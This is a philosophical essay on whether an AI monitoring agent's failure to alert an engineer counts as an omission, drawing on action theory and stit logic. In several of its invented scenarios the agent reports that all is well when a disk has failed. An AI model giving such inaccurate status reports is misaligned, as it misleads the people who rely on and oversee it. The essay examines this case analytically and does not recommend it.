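# Ability and opportunity conditions for attributing omissions to AI systems

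## What omission, ability and opportunity mean, and what an AI system consists of

An omission is a failure to act that is attributed to someone, such as a nurse's failure to give a patient a drug or a driver's failure to signal. Calling a failure an omission seems to imply that the person could have acted. Philosophers of action have argued since the 1960s over whether it does imply this and, if so, what "could have" means. The same question arises for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. These programs are built around a language model, whose success at a task can change with the wording of an instruction or the software around it.

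In an invented case, a company runs a monitoring agent that reads its server logs overnight. The software around the model can give it tools, such as a function that searches a file or sends a message. The operators have written a prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives, which includes an instruction to message the on-call engineer if a disk fails. One night a disk fails, but no message reaches the engineer. Any of the following could be the reason.

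- (a) The agent has no messaging tool, because nobody connected one.
- (b) Somebody connected a working messaging tool, but the list of tools that the model receives leaves it out.
- (c) The tool is on the list, but its credentials (the key that lets it log in to the messaging service) have expired.
- (d) The tool works. Under this prompt the model misreads the log; under a differently worded prompt it reads the same log correctly and sends the message.
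- (e) The tool works. The operators later repeat the night ten times with the same log, prompt and settings, and the model sends the message in three of the ten runs. The real night went the way of the other seven.
- (f) The tool works, and the model sends the message in nearly every repetition. On the real night it did not.

When the model goes wrong in (d), (e) and (f), it reports that all is well and stops without calling the tool. The engineer cannot tell the six nights apart. Whether the agent *omitted* to send the message is harder to settle, and the answer may differ from night to night.

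### Not doing, omitting and trying without success

A non-performance is the fact that someone or something did not do a given thing, whatever the reason. The monitoring agent did not message the engineer, but it also did not message the fire brigade, and a coffee machine did not message anyone. In *The Metaphysics of Omissions*, Bernstein stipulates a sense of "omission" wide enough to cover all of these, and even the failure of rain to fall. Much of her survey is about causation, where this wide usage raises a well-known problem. Suppose a plant dies because the gardener did not water it. The plant would also have lived if the queen of England had watered it, yet her inaction hardly seems to be a cause. One proposal in the survey, McGrath's, is that a norm distinguishes the gardener from the queen, because the gardener had promised to water the plant.

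In the narrower and more usual sense, an omission is a non-performance that one attributes to an agent as its failure to act. Writers disagree about what this attribution requires, but they agree that it requires something. Zimmerman (1981), in *Taking Some of the Mystery out of Omissions*, finds that in every ordinary sense of the word, omitting to do something differs from simply not doing it. Clarke (2012), in *Absence of action*, likewise denies that every absence of an action is an omission. Clarke adds that in many cases no event is the omission. When a man forgets to stop for milk, for example, there is only his drive home. Similarly, the record of an AI agent's run shows what the model wrote, and one can find an omission in it only by comparing the run with something that did not happen.

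The word "fail" is broader than "omit". Kleinig (1986), in *Criminal Liability for Failures to Act*, accepts that someone prevented by an accident from keeping an appointment has failed to keep it, but not that they omitted to keep it, because they lacked the ability.

A failed attempt is a separate case, in which the agent acts to bring about a result but does not achieve it. In an example Zimmerman borrows from Douglas Walton, a man gives his wife the keys to the liquor cabinet. Two weeks later, he tries to break it open for a glass of sherry and fails. He drinks no sherry, but it would be absurd to say he refrained from drinking it.

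A person can also omit to try to do something without omitting to do it. In Zimmerman's main case, a man named Smith sits in a rocking chair on his porch, sees a car accident in the street and decides not to go and help. If someone had secured him to the chair without his knowledge, he could have tried to go but could not have gone. Zimmerman holds that Smith would then have omitted to *try* to go to the victims' aid, but would not have omitted to *go*.

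In version (c), if the model calls the messaging tool and gets an authentication error, the agent has tried and failed to send the message, like the man at the liquor cabinet. If the model never calls the tool, the expired credentials are not why the message wasn't sent. The agent is then in Smith's position, and on Zimmerman's reading it omitted to try to send the message but did not omit to send it. The record of the run shows which case occurred, because it contains a call and an error only in the first. After an error, the agent can also take or not take further steps, such as noting the error where a person will see it.

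How the act is described also matters. In version (d), the agent made a kind of attempt to read the log, which failed, but it did not try to send a message.

### Ability and opportunity

A general ability is the competence to do a kind of thing, which a person keeps even with no chance to use it. A concert pianist stuck in an airport that has no piano still has the general ability to play a Chopin nocturne, because she has the training, the memory and the fingers for it. She lacks an opportunity, meaning the outside conditions that the action requires, in her case an instrument, access to it and some time. A beginner seated at a concert grand has the opportunity but lacks the general ability. Only someone with both has the specific ability, which is being able to do the thing here and now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) makes the same distinction with the example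 of a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet.

In the lecture *Ifs and Cans*, the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that "he can" sometimes means only that a person has the ability, sometimes only that he has the chance, and sometimes that he "really actually fully can here and now", which Austin called the "all-in" use. A tennis player who is no good at the smash could have smashed a high ball, in the sense that he had the chance. A reader with no copy of *Emma* could have read it, in the sense that he knows how to read. Neither could have done it in the all-in sense. "The agent could have sent the message" may therefore be any of three claims, and two people who disagree about it may have different claims in mind. In version (a), the model might be perfectly competent to spot the failure and write the alert, in which case the claim is true in the ability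 sense but false in the all-in sense.

An agent can have the opportunity to do something even when the means are not yet in place. In *I Didn't Think of That*, Clarke imagines someone who cannot change a light bulb in the next minute unless a ladder stands under it. The ladder is leaning against the wall of the same room, but the person can move it in time, so they still have the opportunity to change the bulb. Similarly, whether an agent with an expired credential still has the opportunity to act depends on whether it has some way to renew the credential.

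A person can lack a specific ability even when they have the opportunity to act. In Clarke's example, the guitarist Richard Thompson cannot play when there is no guitar, and he also cannot play when he is sound asleep beside one. While asleep, he keeps his general ability to play, and nothing in his surroundings prevents him. Someone with both the general ability and the opportunity therefore has the specific ability in most cases, but not all.

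Forgetting is the hard case, and the human case closest to version (f). A man promises to bring home milk, starts thinking about his work on the drive, and arrives without it. Clarke holds that the man could have remembered, in the full, all-in sense of "could", because he nearly always remembers in such situations and nothing unusual, such as exhaustion or an emergency, interfered. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless, two philosophers Clarke is answering, say that the man's unawareness deprived him of the opportunity, even if he kept the ability. They describe a driver who notices his mind straying, knows that he may forget, and sinks into intense philosophical thought. Clarke answers that the thinking was not that intense, and that more often the risk of forgetting never occurs to the driver. They also disagree about whether a lapse of attention is like the missing piano or like a competence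 that the man had and did not use. Clarke replies that thinking about work may well have caused the lapse, but that many things cause a person not to act without making him unable to act.

General abilities also differ in how wide a range of conditions they cover. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, imagines four people who can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while music is playing. Marvin needs one particular song, Mary needs heavy metal, Marty needs classical music, and Margot can use any music. They keep these abilities when no music is playing, so they differ in ability rather than opportunity. Kittle concludes that a general ability is judged against a set of hypothetical circumstances, and that something must determine which circumstances belong to that set. The model in version (d), which reads the log correctly under one prompt and not under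 another, has an ability similar to Marvin's, and the similarity is closer the fewer prompts work.

Version (e) raises a question about control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability. Anyone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll it, because they did, but nobody has the intentional ability, which requires control over the result. Control probably comes in degrees, and three successes in ten don't show how much the agent has.

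The same article mentions two ways to connect general and specific abilities. On the first, a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity to exercise it. On the second, to have a general ability is to have the specific one across some range of circumstances. The second has some appeal for language models, because a model only ever runs on a particular input, and all the evidence about its competence comes from such runs. The encyclopedia reserves the word "ability" for agents, so a glass that tends to break when struck has a disposition to break rather than an ability. Anyone who speaks of a model's ability to read a log therefore either grants that the system is an agent or uses the word in a weaker sense, as engineers do when they report what a model can do.

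### How an AI system produces an action

A language model is a trained network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs probabilities for the next one. The software around the model, called scaffolding, does everything else, including sending messages. Scaffolding includes the settings for choosing tokens, any memory between runs, the connections to tools, filters, and the control loop that runs the model repeatedly.

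1. The operators write the prompt, connect the tools and store the credentials. Version (a) goes wrong here. With no messaging tool connected, the rest of the process has nothing to send a message with, unless another tool, such as a command line, happens to offer a way round.
2. The scaffolding assembles the context, which is everything the model has in its input at that moment: the prompt, descriptions of the available tools, earlier messages, and the latest lines of the log. Version (b) goes wrong here. The messaging tool exists and works, but its description never enters the context.
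3. The model turns the context into probabilities, the scaffolding picks a token, adds it to the text, and the two repeat this until the output is complete. Version (d) goes wrong here, because with this prompt in the context the likely continuation is a false report that the disks are healthy. Versions (e) and (f) go wrong here as well. The choice of token is usually partly random, so the same context can lead to an alert in one run and to a report that all is well in the next.
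4. Some of the output may take the form of a tool call, a piece of text in an agreed format that names a tool and fills in its details, such as the engineer's address and the words of the alert. For a system of this kind a tool call is the plainest mark of an attempt.
5. The scaffolding recognises the call and runs the tool. Version (c) goes wrong here, provided that the model made a call: the messaging service refuses the expired key.
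6. The scaffolding adds the outcome to the context, a confirmation or an error, and runs the model again, until the model writes a final answer or the run reaches a limit.

The boundary between the monitoring agent and its surroundings is less clear than the one between the pianist and the airport. If the agent is the model alone, the incomplete tool list in version (b) is part of its surroundings, and the agent lacked an opportunity. If the agent is the model together with its scaffolding, the incomplete list is a fault inside the agent. This seems more like a pianist forgetting that there is a piano in the next room than like a piano being missing. The prompt in version (d) raises the same problem. It is not part of the trained network, but it supplies much of what we would call knowledge of the job in a person.

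Clarke thinks that human forgetting already raises the question of where an agent ends and its environment begins, and he places the power to remember firmly inside the agent. We can call a person forgetful without deciding where her memory is kept. But for an AI system, the boundary between agent and environment is open to choice, and where we draw it changes whether some cases concern ability or opportunity.

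### Omitting, and being responsible for omitting

Whether the agent omitted to send the message is a separate question from whether it is responsible for the omission, meaning that blame or some similar response would be fitting. People often treat these as one question because most of the omissions they mention are blameworthy.

An omission can be blameless. In a variant of the porch case, Smith has to stay by the telephone because kidnappers have taken his daughter, and plenty of other people are there to help the victims. Zimmerman says that Smith still intentionally omits to help them, and that he may do nothing reprehensible. In Zimmerman's other example, Jones runs a mile every weekday morning and never at weekends. Nobody expects him to run on a Sunday and nobody minds that he doesn't, but he could, so in Zimmerman's broad sense he omits to.

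One can also deny that someone omitted to act without judging whether they are to blame. In *Omissions*, a review of a 2014 book by Clarke, Nelkin and Rickless describe his treatment of a man who intends to go to the store but forgets, when the car battery was dead anyway. On Clarke's account, the man failed to go but did not omit to go, which leaves open how he should be judged.

The review describes two standard cases about responsibility for omissions. In Sharks, John sees a child struggling in the water, believes he could easily save the child, and does not bother. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him on the way. In Sloth there are no sharks, but someone is monitoring John's thoughts and would have made him decide against a rescue if he had begun to consider one seriously. John could not have saved the child in either case. Some philosophers nevertheless hold him responsible for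 not saving the child in Sloth, though not in Sharks, where no effort of his would have succeeded. Clarke thinks there is a decent argument for that verdict on Sloth but leaves the matter uncertain. If the verdict is right, John's inability to save the child does not by itself settle whether he is to blame.

Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, therefore treats responsibility as a separate topic and asks whether it requires an ability to do otherwise for both omissions and actions or only for omissions. *Omissions and Other Acts* instead holds that a person must be able to perform an action both to omit it and to be responsible for omitting it, but that he can be responsible for something he did even if he was unable to refrain.

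Combining the two questions causes more confusion with AI systems than with people. Someone who doubts that software can deserve blame may therefore conclude that it cannot omit anything. That conclusion might be true, but the example of Smith beside his telephone shows that it does not follow. Blame can also fall on someone other than the agent. In version (a), one may hold that the agent omitted nothing and that the person who never connected the tool is responsible for the engineer not being woken.

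There are four competing views on whether the silence was the agent's omission. On the first, it was an omission only if the agent had both the ability and the opportunity to send the message, much as the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright defined forbearing as not doing what one can do. On the second, it was an omission if someone could properly expect the message from the agent, even if the agent had no means of sending it. On the third, whether the agent "could have" sent the message depends on what is held fixed (the prompt, the tool list, the random choice of tokens), so the same silence may count as an omission under one choice and not under another. On the fourth, AI systems never omit anything, and every omission in the case belongs to the people who built the agent, set it up or relied on it.

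## The view that an omission requires ability and opportunity

Some people hold that an agent omits to do something only if they had the ability and opportunity to do it. This rules out cases like a farmer not stopping the rain that wets his hay, which nobody would call an omission. If not doing something were enough for an omission, the farmer would have omitted countless impossible things, and calling something an omission would tell us nothing about him.

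Proponents of this view hold that there is no omission where ability or opportunity is missing, even if someone expected the act. They need not claim that these two conditions are sufficient. If the monitoring agent had the fire brigade's address, it could have messaged them too, but few people would call its failure to do so an omission. Clarke suggests that an unintentional omission may also require a norm that calls for the act.

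### Von Wright on forbearing

Georg Henrik von Wright stated the view precisely in *Norm and Action* (1963), which is online in the Gifford Archives. In the chapter *Act and Ability*, he says that an agent "forbears" to do a thing on some occasion if and only if he can do it but does not. People therefore do not forbear to change the weather, because they cannot change it, and no one forbears to close a window that is already closed.

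The closed window is a case of missing opportunity. Von Wright calls an occasion an opportunity for an act if it has a general feature that makes the act logically possible. Someone can open a window only while it is closed. The change must also be one that would not happen "of itself". If a spring pulls a door open whenever it closes, there is no such act as opening that door.

An agent can have an opportunity to act when no instruction applies. In another chapter, *The Analysis of Norms*, von Wright describes an order to shut a window if it starts raining. He calls the order hypothetical because it applies only if a condition holds in addition to the opportunity to act. The operators' instruction to message the engineer if a disk fails has the same form. On a night when every disk is healthy, the agent could message the engineer and forbears to, without breaking the instruction.

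Von Wright distinguishes two senses of "can do". The "can do" of ability is know-how, and the test for it is success on most of the occasions when the agent sets about the task. A man who once opens a complicated lock by fumbling with it does not have the ability to open such locks. The "can do" of success concerns a single occasion, and the only test is whether the agent's efforts work. The definition of forbearing uses the first sense. This is clear because von Wright holds that an agent who tries to do something within his ability and fails has forborne to do it, even though he could not have done it on that occasion in the sense of success. Von Wright presents this as a choice about terminology and says that one could also place a failed attempt between doing and forbearing.

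Von Wright's requirement is therefore weaker than the view people usually associate with him. A jammed window is closed and will not open by itself, so his definition, read literally, counts it as an opportunity to open the window. The same goes for version (c) of the monitoring case, in which the messaging tool's credentials have expired. If the agent usually succeeds in sending messages, it has the ability, and it forbears to send this one even though the messaging service would have rejected it. Von Wright accepts this sort of result, since he says that to hinder someone from doing a thing is to force him to forbear it. Anyone who thinks that expired credentials rule out an omission needs a stronger condition, under which a working tool is part of the opportunity.

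The definition also requires little of the agent's state of mind. Von Wright calls it the weakest in a series of senses of "forbear". In stronger senses, an agent forbears only what he knows he can do, or only what he knows he can do and decides not to do. In the strongest sense, he is also tempted to do it. The weakest sense suits software because one can apply it without deciding whether a model knows anything.

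An agent who lacks the ability to do something does not forbear to do it. *The Logic of Action*, the next chapter of the book, gives the example of a child who has learnt to open a window but not to close it. When the window is open, the child neither closes it nor forbears to close it. Von Wright also describes a man on the bank of a river that is too wide for him to swim across, though he is not certain of this. If he stays on the bank, he forbears to *try* to cross, but he does not forbear to cross. A man who could swim across but stayed on the bank would look exactly the same. Similarly, two silent agents can leave identical logs even when only one of them could have delivered a message.

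In *Norms and Existence*, von Wright applies this to orders. An officer orders a soldier to swim across a river, and the soldier refuses because he can't swim that far. If he can prove it, a court martial cannot punish him for disobeying, because a person can disobey only where obedience is possible. It may still punish him for the way he answered the officer, or for not having learnt to swim when his training required it. Von Wright separates three reasons why an order may not be carried out: the subject disobeys, something prevents him from succeeding, or he cannot do that kind of thing at all. Each calls for a different repair, so an operator who finds that a messaging service refused the agent's call has no reason to retrain the model. The Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's template for criminal law, similarly limits liability for omissions to acts the person was physically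 capable of performing.

None of this proves that an omission requires ability and opportunity. Von Wright says that we decide whether to adopt the principle "ought implies can", and that its purpose is to shape the concept of a norm. One might say the same of his definition of forbearing. It makes a useful distinction, but someone with other purposes could define forbearing differently.

### A logic of refraining

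*The deliberative stit* (Belnap and Horty 1995) develops a formal logic of agency in which refraining also requires ability. "Stit" is short for "sees to it that". In this logic, time is a tree that branches towards the future, and several histories, or complete courses of events, pass through any moment. An agent's choice rules out some of these histories but usually leaves more than one, because chance and other agents also affect what happens.

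Write S(A) for "the agent sees to it that A". S(A) is true on a history, at a given moment, when two conditions hold:

1. A is true on every history that the agent's choice leaves open.
2. A is false on at least one history that was possible at that moment.

The first condition requires that the agent's choice guarantee A. The second excludes anything that would have happened anyway. *Seeing to it that*, a set of course notes on the logic from Ruhr-Universität Bochum, gives the example of a day on which rain is certain. Under the first condition alone, anyone who did anything that day would count as seeing to it that it rains.

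An agent refrains from A when it sees to it that it does not see to it that A, written S(¬S(A)), where ¬ means "not". Suppose S(¬S(A)) is true on the actual history. By the first condition, ¬S(A) is true on every history that the agent's choice leaves open, including the actual one, so the agent did not see to it that A. By the second condition, ¬S(A) is false on some other history that was possible at that moment. S(A) is true on that history, so the agent had another choice by which it would have seen to it that A.

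The reasoning also works in reverse. Whether S(A) is true depends only on which choice the agent makes. If S(A) is false on one history, it is false on every history that the same choice leaves open, which gives the first condition for S(¬S(A)). If the agent had another choice by which it would have seen to it that A, the second condition holds as well. Writing ∧ for "and" and ◇ for "it was possible that", we get:

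S(¬S(A)) ↔ ¬S(A) ∧ ◇S(A)

The right-hand side has the form of von Wright's definition of refraining, on which the agent could have done something but did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* credits him with this account and notes that the two accounts are provably equivalent in some frameworks. It also follows that an agent can refrain from something exactly when it can do it. Von Wright likewise held that the abilities to do and to forbear are reciprocal.

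Suppose that after reading the log, the monitoring agent can either call the messaging tool or report that all is well. The engineer's phone may be on or off, which the agent does not control. That gives four histories.

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's choice | call | call | report | report |
| Engineer's phone | on | off | on | off |
| The agent makes a call | yes | yes | no | no |
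| Service accepts the alert (valid key) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Service accepts the alert (expired key) | no | no | no | no |
| Phone rings (valid key) | yes | no | no | no |

Suppose the night follows h3. If the key is valid, calling the tool would have guaranteed that the service accepted the alert, and on some histories the service does not accept it. The agent could therefore have seen to it that the service accepted the alert, and it refrained from doing so. If the key has expired, the service does not accept the alert on any history, so the agent did not refrain from getting it accepted, although it did refrain from making the call.

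The last row shows how strict the logic is. Even with a valid key, neither choice guarantees that the phone rings, so the agent did not refrain from making it ring, although a call might well have worked. In a similar case from the Bochum notes, a great seminar takes place only if the student studies and the professor prepares, so they can see to it together but not alone. By the same reasoning, an agent using a messaging service that loses one message in a thousand would be unable to deliver anything. Von Wright's standard of success on most occasions is closer to how people talk about ability.

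The derivation also gives the view only limited support. The ability requirement comes from the second condition, which is part of the definition of S. In a version of the logic without that condition, an agent that does not see to something always sees to it that it does not, so everyone would refrain from making it rain. The proof shows that the definitions fit together, but someone who rejects the ability requirement can reject the second condition too. The logic also takes the agent's choices as given, but in version (d), where the model misreads the log under one prompt and not under another, the dispute is about whether calling the tool was one of the agent's choices.

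### Responsibility in Sharks and Sloth

Philosophers have mostly tested the ability requirement on cases about responsibility. In both Sharks and Sloth, John decides not to save a drowning child. In Sharks, hidden sharks would have stopped the rescue. In Sloth, a hidden monitor would have stopped John from deciding to attempt it, but never has to intervene. If John had somehow decided to save the child in Sloth, nothing would have prevented him from doing it.

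John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza at first treated actions and omissions differently, for reasons that Whiteley (1992) sets out in *The Requirement of Alternative Possibilities for Moral Responsibility*. In one case, Mary saves a drowning child for her own reasons, but a device in her brain would have made her do it if she had decided not to. She could not have done otherwise, but she is still responsible for the rescue. For omissions, Fischer and Ravizza accepted Peter van Inwagen's principle that a person is responsible for failing to do something only if he could have done it. In their early example, a child drowns one second after a man on the beach decides not to help. The man may be responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child.

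Some philosophers hold that the word "omit" implies "can" by definition. Whiteley reports that Fischer and Ravizza rejected this assumption and suggested that anyone who insists on it should talk about a "failure to act" instead.

Harry Frankfurt objected in 1994 that Sharks is the wrong case to compare with a rescue like Mary's. The device in her brain would have interfered with her decision, whereas the sharks would have stopped John after he had decided. Sloth is a closer match, because the monitor there would also have interfered with the decision. In Sloth, John seems responsible for not saving the child, even though he could not have done so. Frankfurt asked why actions and omissions would require different kinds of control.

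In a 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza agreed about Sloth and dropped the asymmetry. On their new account, as Clarke describes it, a person is responsible for how he moves his body if the movement comes from a process of his own, such as ordinary deliberation, that responds well enough to reasons. When an omission involves an outcome in the world, the outcome must also depend on how he moves. John is not responsible in Sharks, because he would not have saved the child even if he had jumped in. He is responsible in Sloth, because a swim would have saved the child and his own deliberation kept him on the beach. Neither verdict relies on whether John was able to save the child.

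### Clarke's condition

Clarke argues that Fischer and Ravizza's account goes wrong in several cases. In Itch, a man's head itches and he decides not to scratch it. Sue is standing behind him and would have grabbed his arm if he had tried. Clarke thinks the man may be responsible for not trying to scratch, but is not responsible for not scratching. Fischer and Ravizza's account apparently allows that he is responsible for both, because his arm stays still as a result of his own deliberation, which would have responded to good reasons for scratching if Sue had not been there.

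They disagree openly about Penned-In Sharks. In this case, a man keeps the sharks in a pen and would release them if anyone tried to save the child. John does not try, and Fischer and Ravizza hold him responsible for not saving the child. They ask what would have happened if he had swum out and no new event had started a separate causal chain. They count the opening of the gate as such an event, so in the scenario they consider, the gate stays closed and John saves the child.

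Clarke replies that John is no more responsible than in Sharks. If an excited shark would have rammed the gate and broken it, John would clearly not be responsible, and it should not matter that a man would have opened it instead. Holding fixed that the gate stays closed also causes a problem in the opposite case. Suppose that the sharks are loose, but a marine biologist would have lured them into a pen if John had tried to swim out. If we hold fixed that she does nothing, the sharks eat him and he seems excused, even though he would have succeeded. Clarke's arguments seem right. What matters is how an attempt would have gone, including anything the attempt would have set off.

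Clarke himself proposes that a person is responsible for omitting to do something only if he would have been able to do it if he had intended to. The person in Sloth meets this condition, but the people in Sharks, Itch and Penned-In Sharks do not, so they are not responsible. Clarke tests the proposal with Switch, which differs from Itch only in when Sue would have intervened. She does nothing in either case, but in Itch she would have acted after the man formed the intention to scratch. In Switch, she would have prevented him from forming it, but if she had failed, she would have let him scratch. Clarke thinks that the man in Switch can be responsible for not scratching.

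Carolina Sartorio's example Planted Sharks showed that the condition needed revision. In it, I released sharks into the water yesterday so that nobody could save a drowning child. Today a child is drowning and I stay on the beach. Even if I had intended to save the child, I would not have been able to, but this hardly excuses me. Clarke therefore allows that a person can be responsible for an omission if he would have been able to act had he intended to, or if he is responsible for the fact that he would not have been able to.

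Planted Sharks is awkward for the view that an omission requires ability, since I seem responsible for not saving a child whom I could not save. A defender of the view can reply that I did not omit to save the child today, but am responsible for the death because of what I did yesterday. A similar account applies to von Wright's soldier, whom a court may punish for not having learnt to swim. This reply keeps the requirement, but it implies that I omitted nothing while I stood and watched.

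Clarke does not think his condition is enough for responsibility, because the person must also have had the power to form the intention. If the monitor in Sloth had already removed John's power to intend a rescue, John would not be responsible, even though he could still have saved the child if he had intended to. So the verdict on Sloth depends on the monitor being ready to act but not having acted. Clarke also admits that his argument rests on judgements about cases. If reasonable people cannot agree on the cases, he writes, perhaps they cannot settle on any theory of this kind.

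Clarke's condition is about responsibility, but it can also serve as a reading of the "could have" in an omission. Unlike the two earlier definitions, it then separates Sharks from Sloth, and it does so in the way that most of these philosophers find right. On von Wright's definition, John forbears to save the child in both cases if he can normally make such a rescue, since hidden obstacles do not remove his ability. In the stit logic he refrains in neither, because he saves the child on no possible history. Clarke's condition is probably the best version of the ability requirement for someone who wants to defend it.

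### Expired credentials and output filters

Applying Clarke's condition to the monitoring agent requires a substitute for an intention. Either text in which the model plans to send an alert or the tool call itself would do, and neither requires assuming that the software has a mind.

If the model never called the tool, version (c) resembles Sharks, because the messaging service would have refused the expired key. Clarke's condition therefore gives the same result as Zimmerman's reading of that night. The agent may have omitted to try to deliver the message, but it did not omit to deliver it. Clarke gives a similar case in which a man forgets to buy milk on his way home, and the shop has none anyway. The man is not responsible for not buying milk, though he may be responsible for not trying to.

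The result can depend on how the act is described. Suppose that in other runs the agent reacts to a refused key by sending an email, and that the email arrives. The agent could then have alerted the engineer, though not through the messaging tool. An investigator would therefore need to know what the agent usually does after an error.

Version (c) could also resemble Planted Sharks if the agent itself had disabled the key the day before, during another maintenance job. On Clarke's revised condition, the disabled key excuses the agent only if the agent is not responsible for disabling it. In Planted Sharks, I release the sharks to prevent a rescue. An agent that disables a key by mistake is a much less clear case. If software cannot be responsible for anything, the revision makes no difference.

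In versions (d), (e) and (f), the tool works and a call would have gone through, so Clarke's condition holds in all three. The dispute is over whether a model also meets his further requirement, the power to form the intention, when it forms the plan under only some prompts or in only some runs.

An output filter, which is software that checks what the model writes and blocks some of it, is harder to classify. Suppose that the key is valid but a filter would have blocked the alert because the alert's text contains a server address that looks like confidential data. The model never wrote an alert that night, so the filter had nothing to block. Most filters of this kind check a finished tool call. They would have stopped the message after the model had produced it, just as Sue in Itch would have grabbed the man's arm. A case with such a filter is therefore like Sharks, and the agent did not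 omit to deliver the message, even though the filter, like the monitor in Sloth, watched without intervening.

It should make no difference whether the filter runs all the time or switches on only when it detects something suspicious. A filter that switches on is like the sharks in the pen. Fischer and Ravizza's treatment of that case would suggest that the agent could be responsible for the undelivered message, but if Clarke is right about the pen, the agent could not be responsible.

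Other designs are closer to Sloth. Some models write out a plan before they act. A filter could read this text, delete any plan to contact someone, and make the model continue from an earlier point. Suppose that any plan the filter missed would have led to a successful call. On a night when the model never started such a plan, this filter would be in the same position as John's monitor, and the agent may have omitted to send the message. The comparison works only if the model has a plan before it acts on it. If a model writes the tool call straight away, this kind of filter has no plan to delete.

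Finally, the scaffolding could set the probability of every token that begins a tool call to zero. This block would be in force at every step, whether or not the model was about to make a call, so the case differs from Sloth. If the agent is the model alone, the block is an outside obstacle, like the steel bars around a man's arm in another of Clarke's examples, which would stop him from scratching his head. If the agent includes the scaffolding, it has lost the power to make a call. In either case, the agent did not omit to send the message.

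## The view that an unmet expectation is enough

Under Clarke's condition, an agent's silence is an omission only if the agent could have acted. On another view, a non-performance is an omission when a norm, a role or an expectation called for the act, whether or not the agent could have performed it. The operators had instructed the monitoring agent to message the engineer if a disk failed, but nobody had instructed it to message the fire brigade, so only its failure to message the engineer was an omission. On this view, the agent omitted to message the engineer on all six nights, including night (a), when it had no messaging tool.

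The view also deals with the farmer who does not stop the rain. Nobody required him to stop it, so he omitted nothing.

The approach suits software well because an operator usually decides what a system should do before anyone knows how well it will do it. A contract for the monitoring service might require an alert within five minutes of a disk failure. An investigator can then find an omission by comparing the night's record with the contract, without rerunning the model under other prompts, deciding where the agent ends and its surroundings begin, or asking whether software has intentions. The customer also has the same complaint on each of the six nights. But the repair is different each time, and the verdict doesn't help find it.

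### What a thing is supposed to do

McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, gives a detailed account of the norms involved, but she uses it to answer the different question of which omissions are causes. She calls every non-occurrence an omission, though she grants that the word may sound right only when someone failed to do what she ought to have done. In her version of the gardener and queen of England example, Barry has promised to water Alice's plant and Carlos, in Australia, has never heard of it, so only Barry's failure seems to be a cause of the plant's death.

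Barry's greater likelihood of watering the plant does not explain the difference. McGrath imagines Larry, a habitual liar who promises to water plants because he wants to see them die. A neighbour almost passed the window that day, and would have broken in to water the drooping plant if they had seen it. The neighbour came closer to saving the plant than Larry did, yet only Larry's failure is a cause of its death. Moral duty does not always explain the difference either. An alarm clock has no moral duties, but its failure to ring can make its owner late. A hit man's failure to shoot his target is one of the causes of the target boarding a plane, though he had no moral duty to shoot.

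Expectation, in the sense of prediction, does not explain the difference either. Larry can fabricate evidence that a woman named Iris will water the plant. It is then more reasonable to expect the watering from Iris than from Larry, but only his failure to water it is a cause. "Expect" is also ambiguous when people talk about AI systems. An operator who knows that an agent fails to send most of its alerts no longer predicts that it will send one, but may still demand that it does. The view that an unmet expectation is enough needs "expect" to mean "demand".

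McGrath's own proposal relies on what is "normal", by which she means what is supposed to happen relative to some standard. Leaving aside a clause for longer causal chains, an omission causes an event when:

1. the omission and the event both occur;
2. an act of the omitted kind would have prevented the event;
3. relative to some actual standard, if something had prevented the event, it would have been normal for an act of that kind to do so.

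The standards can come from promises, an artefact's design, biology or mere regularity. A hiker who has watered a wild plant every week departs from a standard if he misses a week, even though nobody asked him to start. An agent that has sent a status message every morning for a year without being told to might acquire a standard in the same way.

Standards can also conflict. By the fish shop's standards, lobsters are supposed to be in the tank, but by biological standards they are supposed to be at the bottom of the ocean. One standard is enough for McGrath's third condition. If the operators' instruction requires an alert and a confidentiality rule forbids it, the agent's silence meets the condition because it violates the instruction, even though an alert would have violated the rule.

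None of the three conditions concerns ability. *Absence and Abnormality* restates the version McGrath published in 2005, again with only two requirements: the event depends on the absence, and the missing act is a normal preventer of the event. McGrath notes that even an unreliable alarm clock is supposed to ring on time, and the same seems true of a clock with a broken bell. She therefore leaves open whether ability is required.

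Her second condition has a related effect, because it excludes acts that would not have helped. In one example, Alice asks Barry to turn on a sprinkler that would have broken down before any water reached the plant. McGrath finds it less clear that Barry's failure to turn it on is a cause of the plant's death. Similarly, on night (c), a call to the messaging tool would not have woken the engineer, so the missing call was not a cause of the engineer sleeping through the failure. But a delivered message would have woken the engineer, so the missing delivery was a cause, even if the agent had no way to deliver one.

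### A duty that the agent is able to fulfil

Other norm-based accounts include ability from the start. According to Paprzycka, in *When an Action is an Intentional Omission*, an agent intentionally omits to do something if and only if:

1. the agent should do it, for example because of a duty, or because it is reasonable to expect it of the agent;
2. the agent is able to do it;
3. the agent does not do it;
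4. the agent is aware of all this.

The agent does not have to intend to leave the thing undone. In one of Paprzycka's examples, a man starts filling in his tax forms, then lies on the couch with a novel, knowing that he will miss the deadline. He intentionally omits to file his taxes even though he tried to file them. If a heart attack had stopped him halfway through the forms, he would arguably have been unable to file them, so the second condition would fail.

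Paprzycka explains omission in general as failing to do what one should have done. Her definition of intentional omission also requires ability, but her general explanation leaves open whether unintentional omissions require it too.

She admits that the notion of ability is unclear and, as a first approximation, treats it as reliability. A person with early Parkinson's disease may hit the right button only now and then, so in this sense he is unable to press it. He may still be able *not* to press it, so he would be a poor traffic controller but a good night guard in an aquarium where the job is to leave certain buttons alone.

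By this standard, the agent in version (e), which sends the message in three runs out of ten, is unable to send it. The agent in version (f) is able to, but it reported that all was well, so it probably fails the fourth condition. A better candidate for an intentional omission would be a run in which the model writes that the disk has failed, that it should send a message and that the tool works, and then stops. Even then, we would have to accept the written text as a substitute for awareness.

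Paprzycka supports the norm-based account by showing how much it could explain, including the results of a well-known experiment by Joshua Knobe. In Knobe's story, a company chairman approves a new programme to make a profit and says that he does not care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of participants agreed that he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped the environment, 77% disagreed that he had helped it intentionally, although his attitude was the same.

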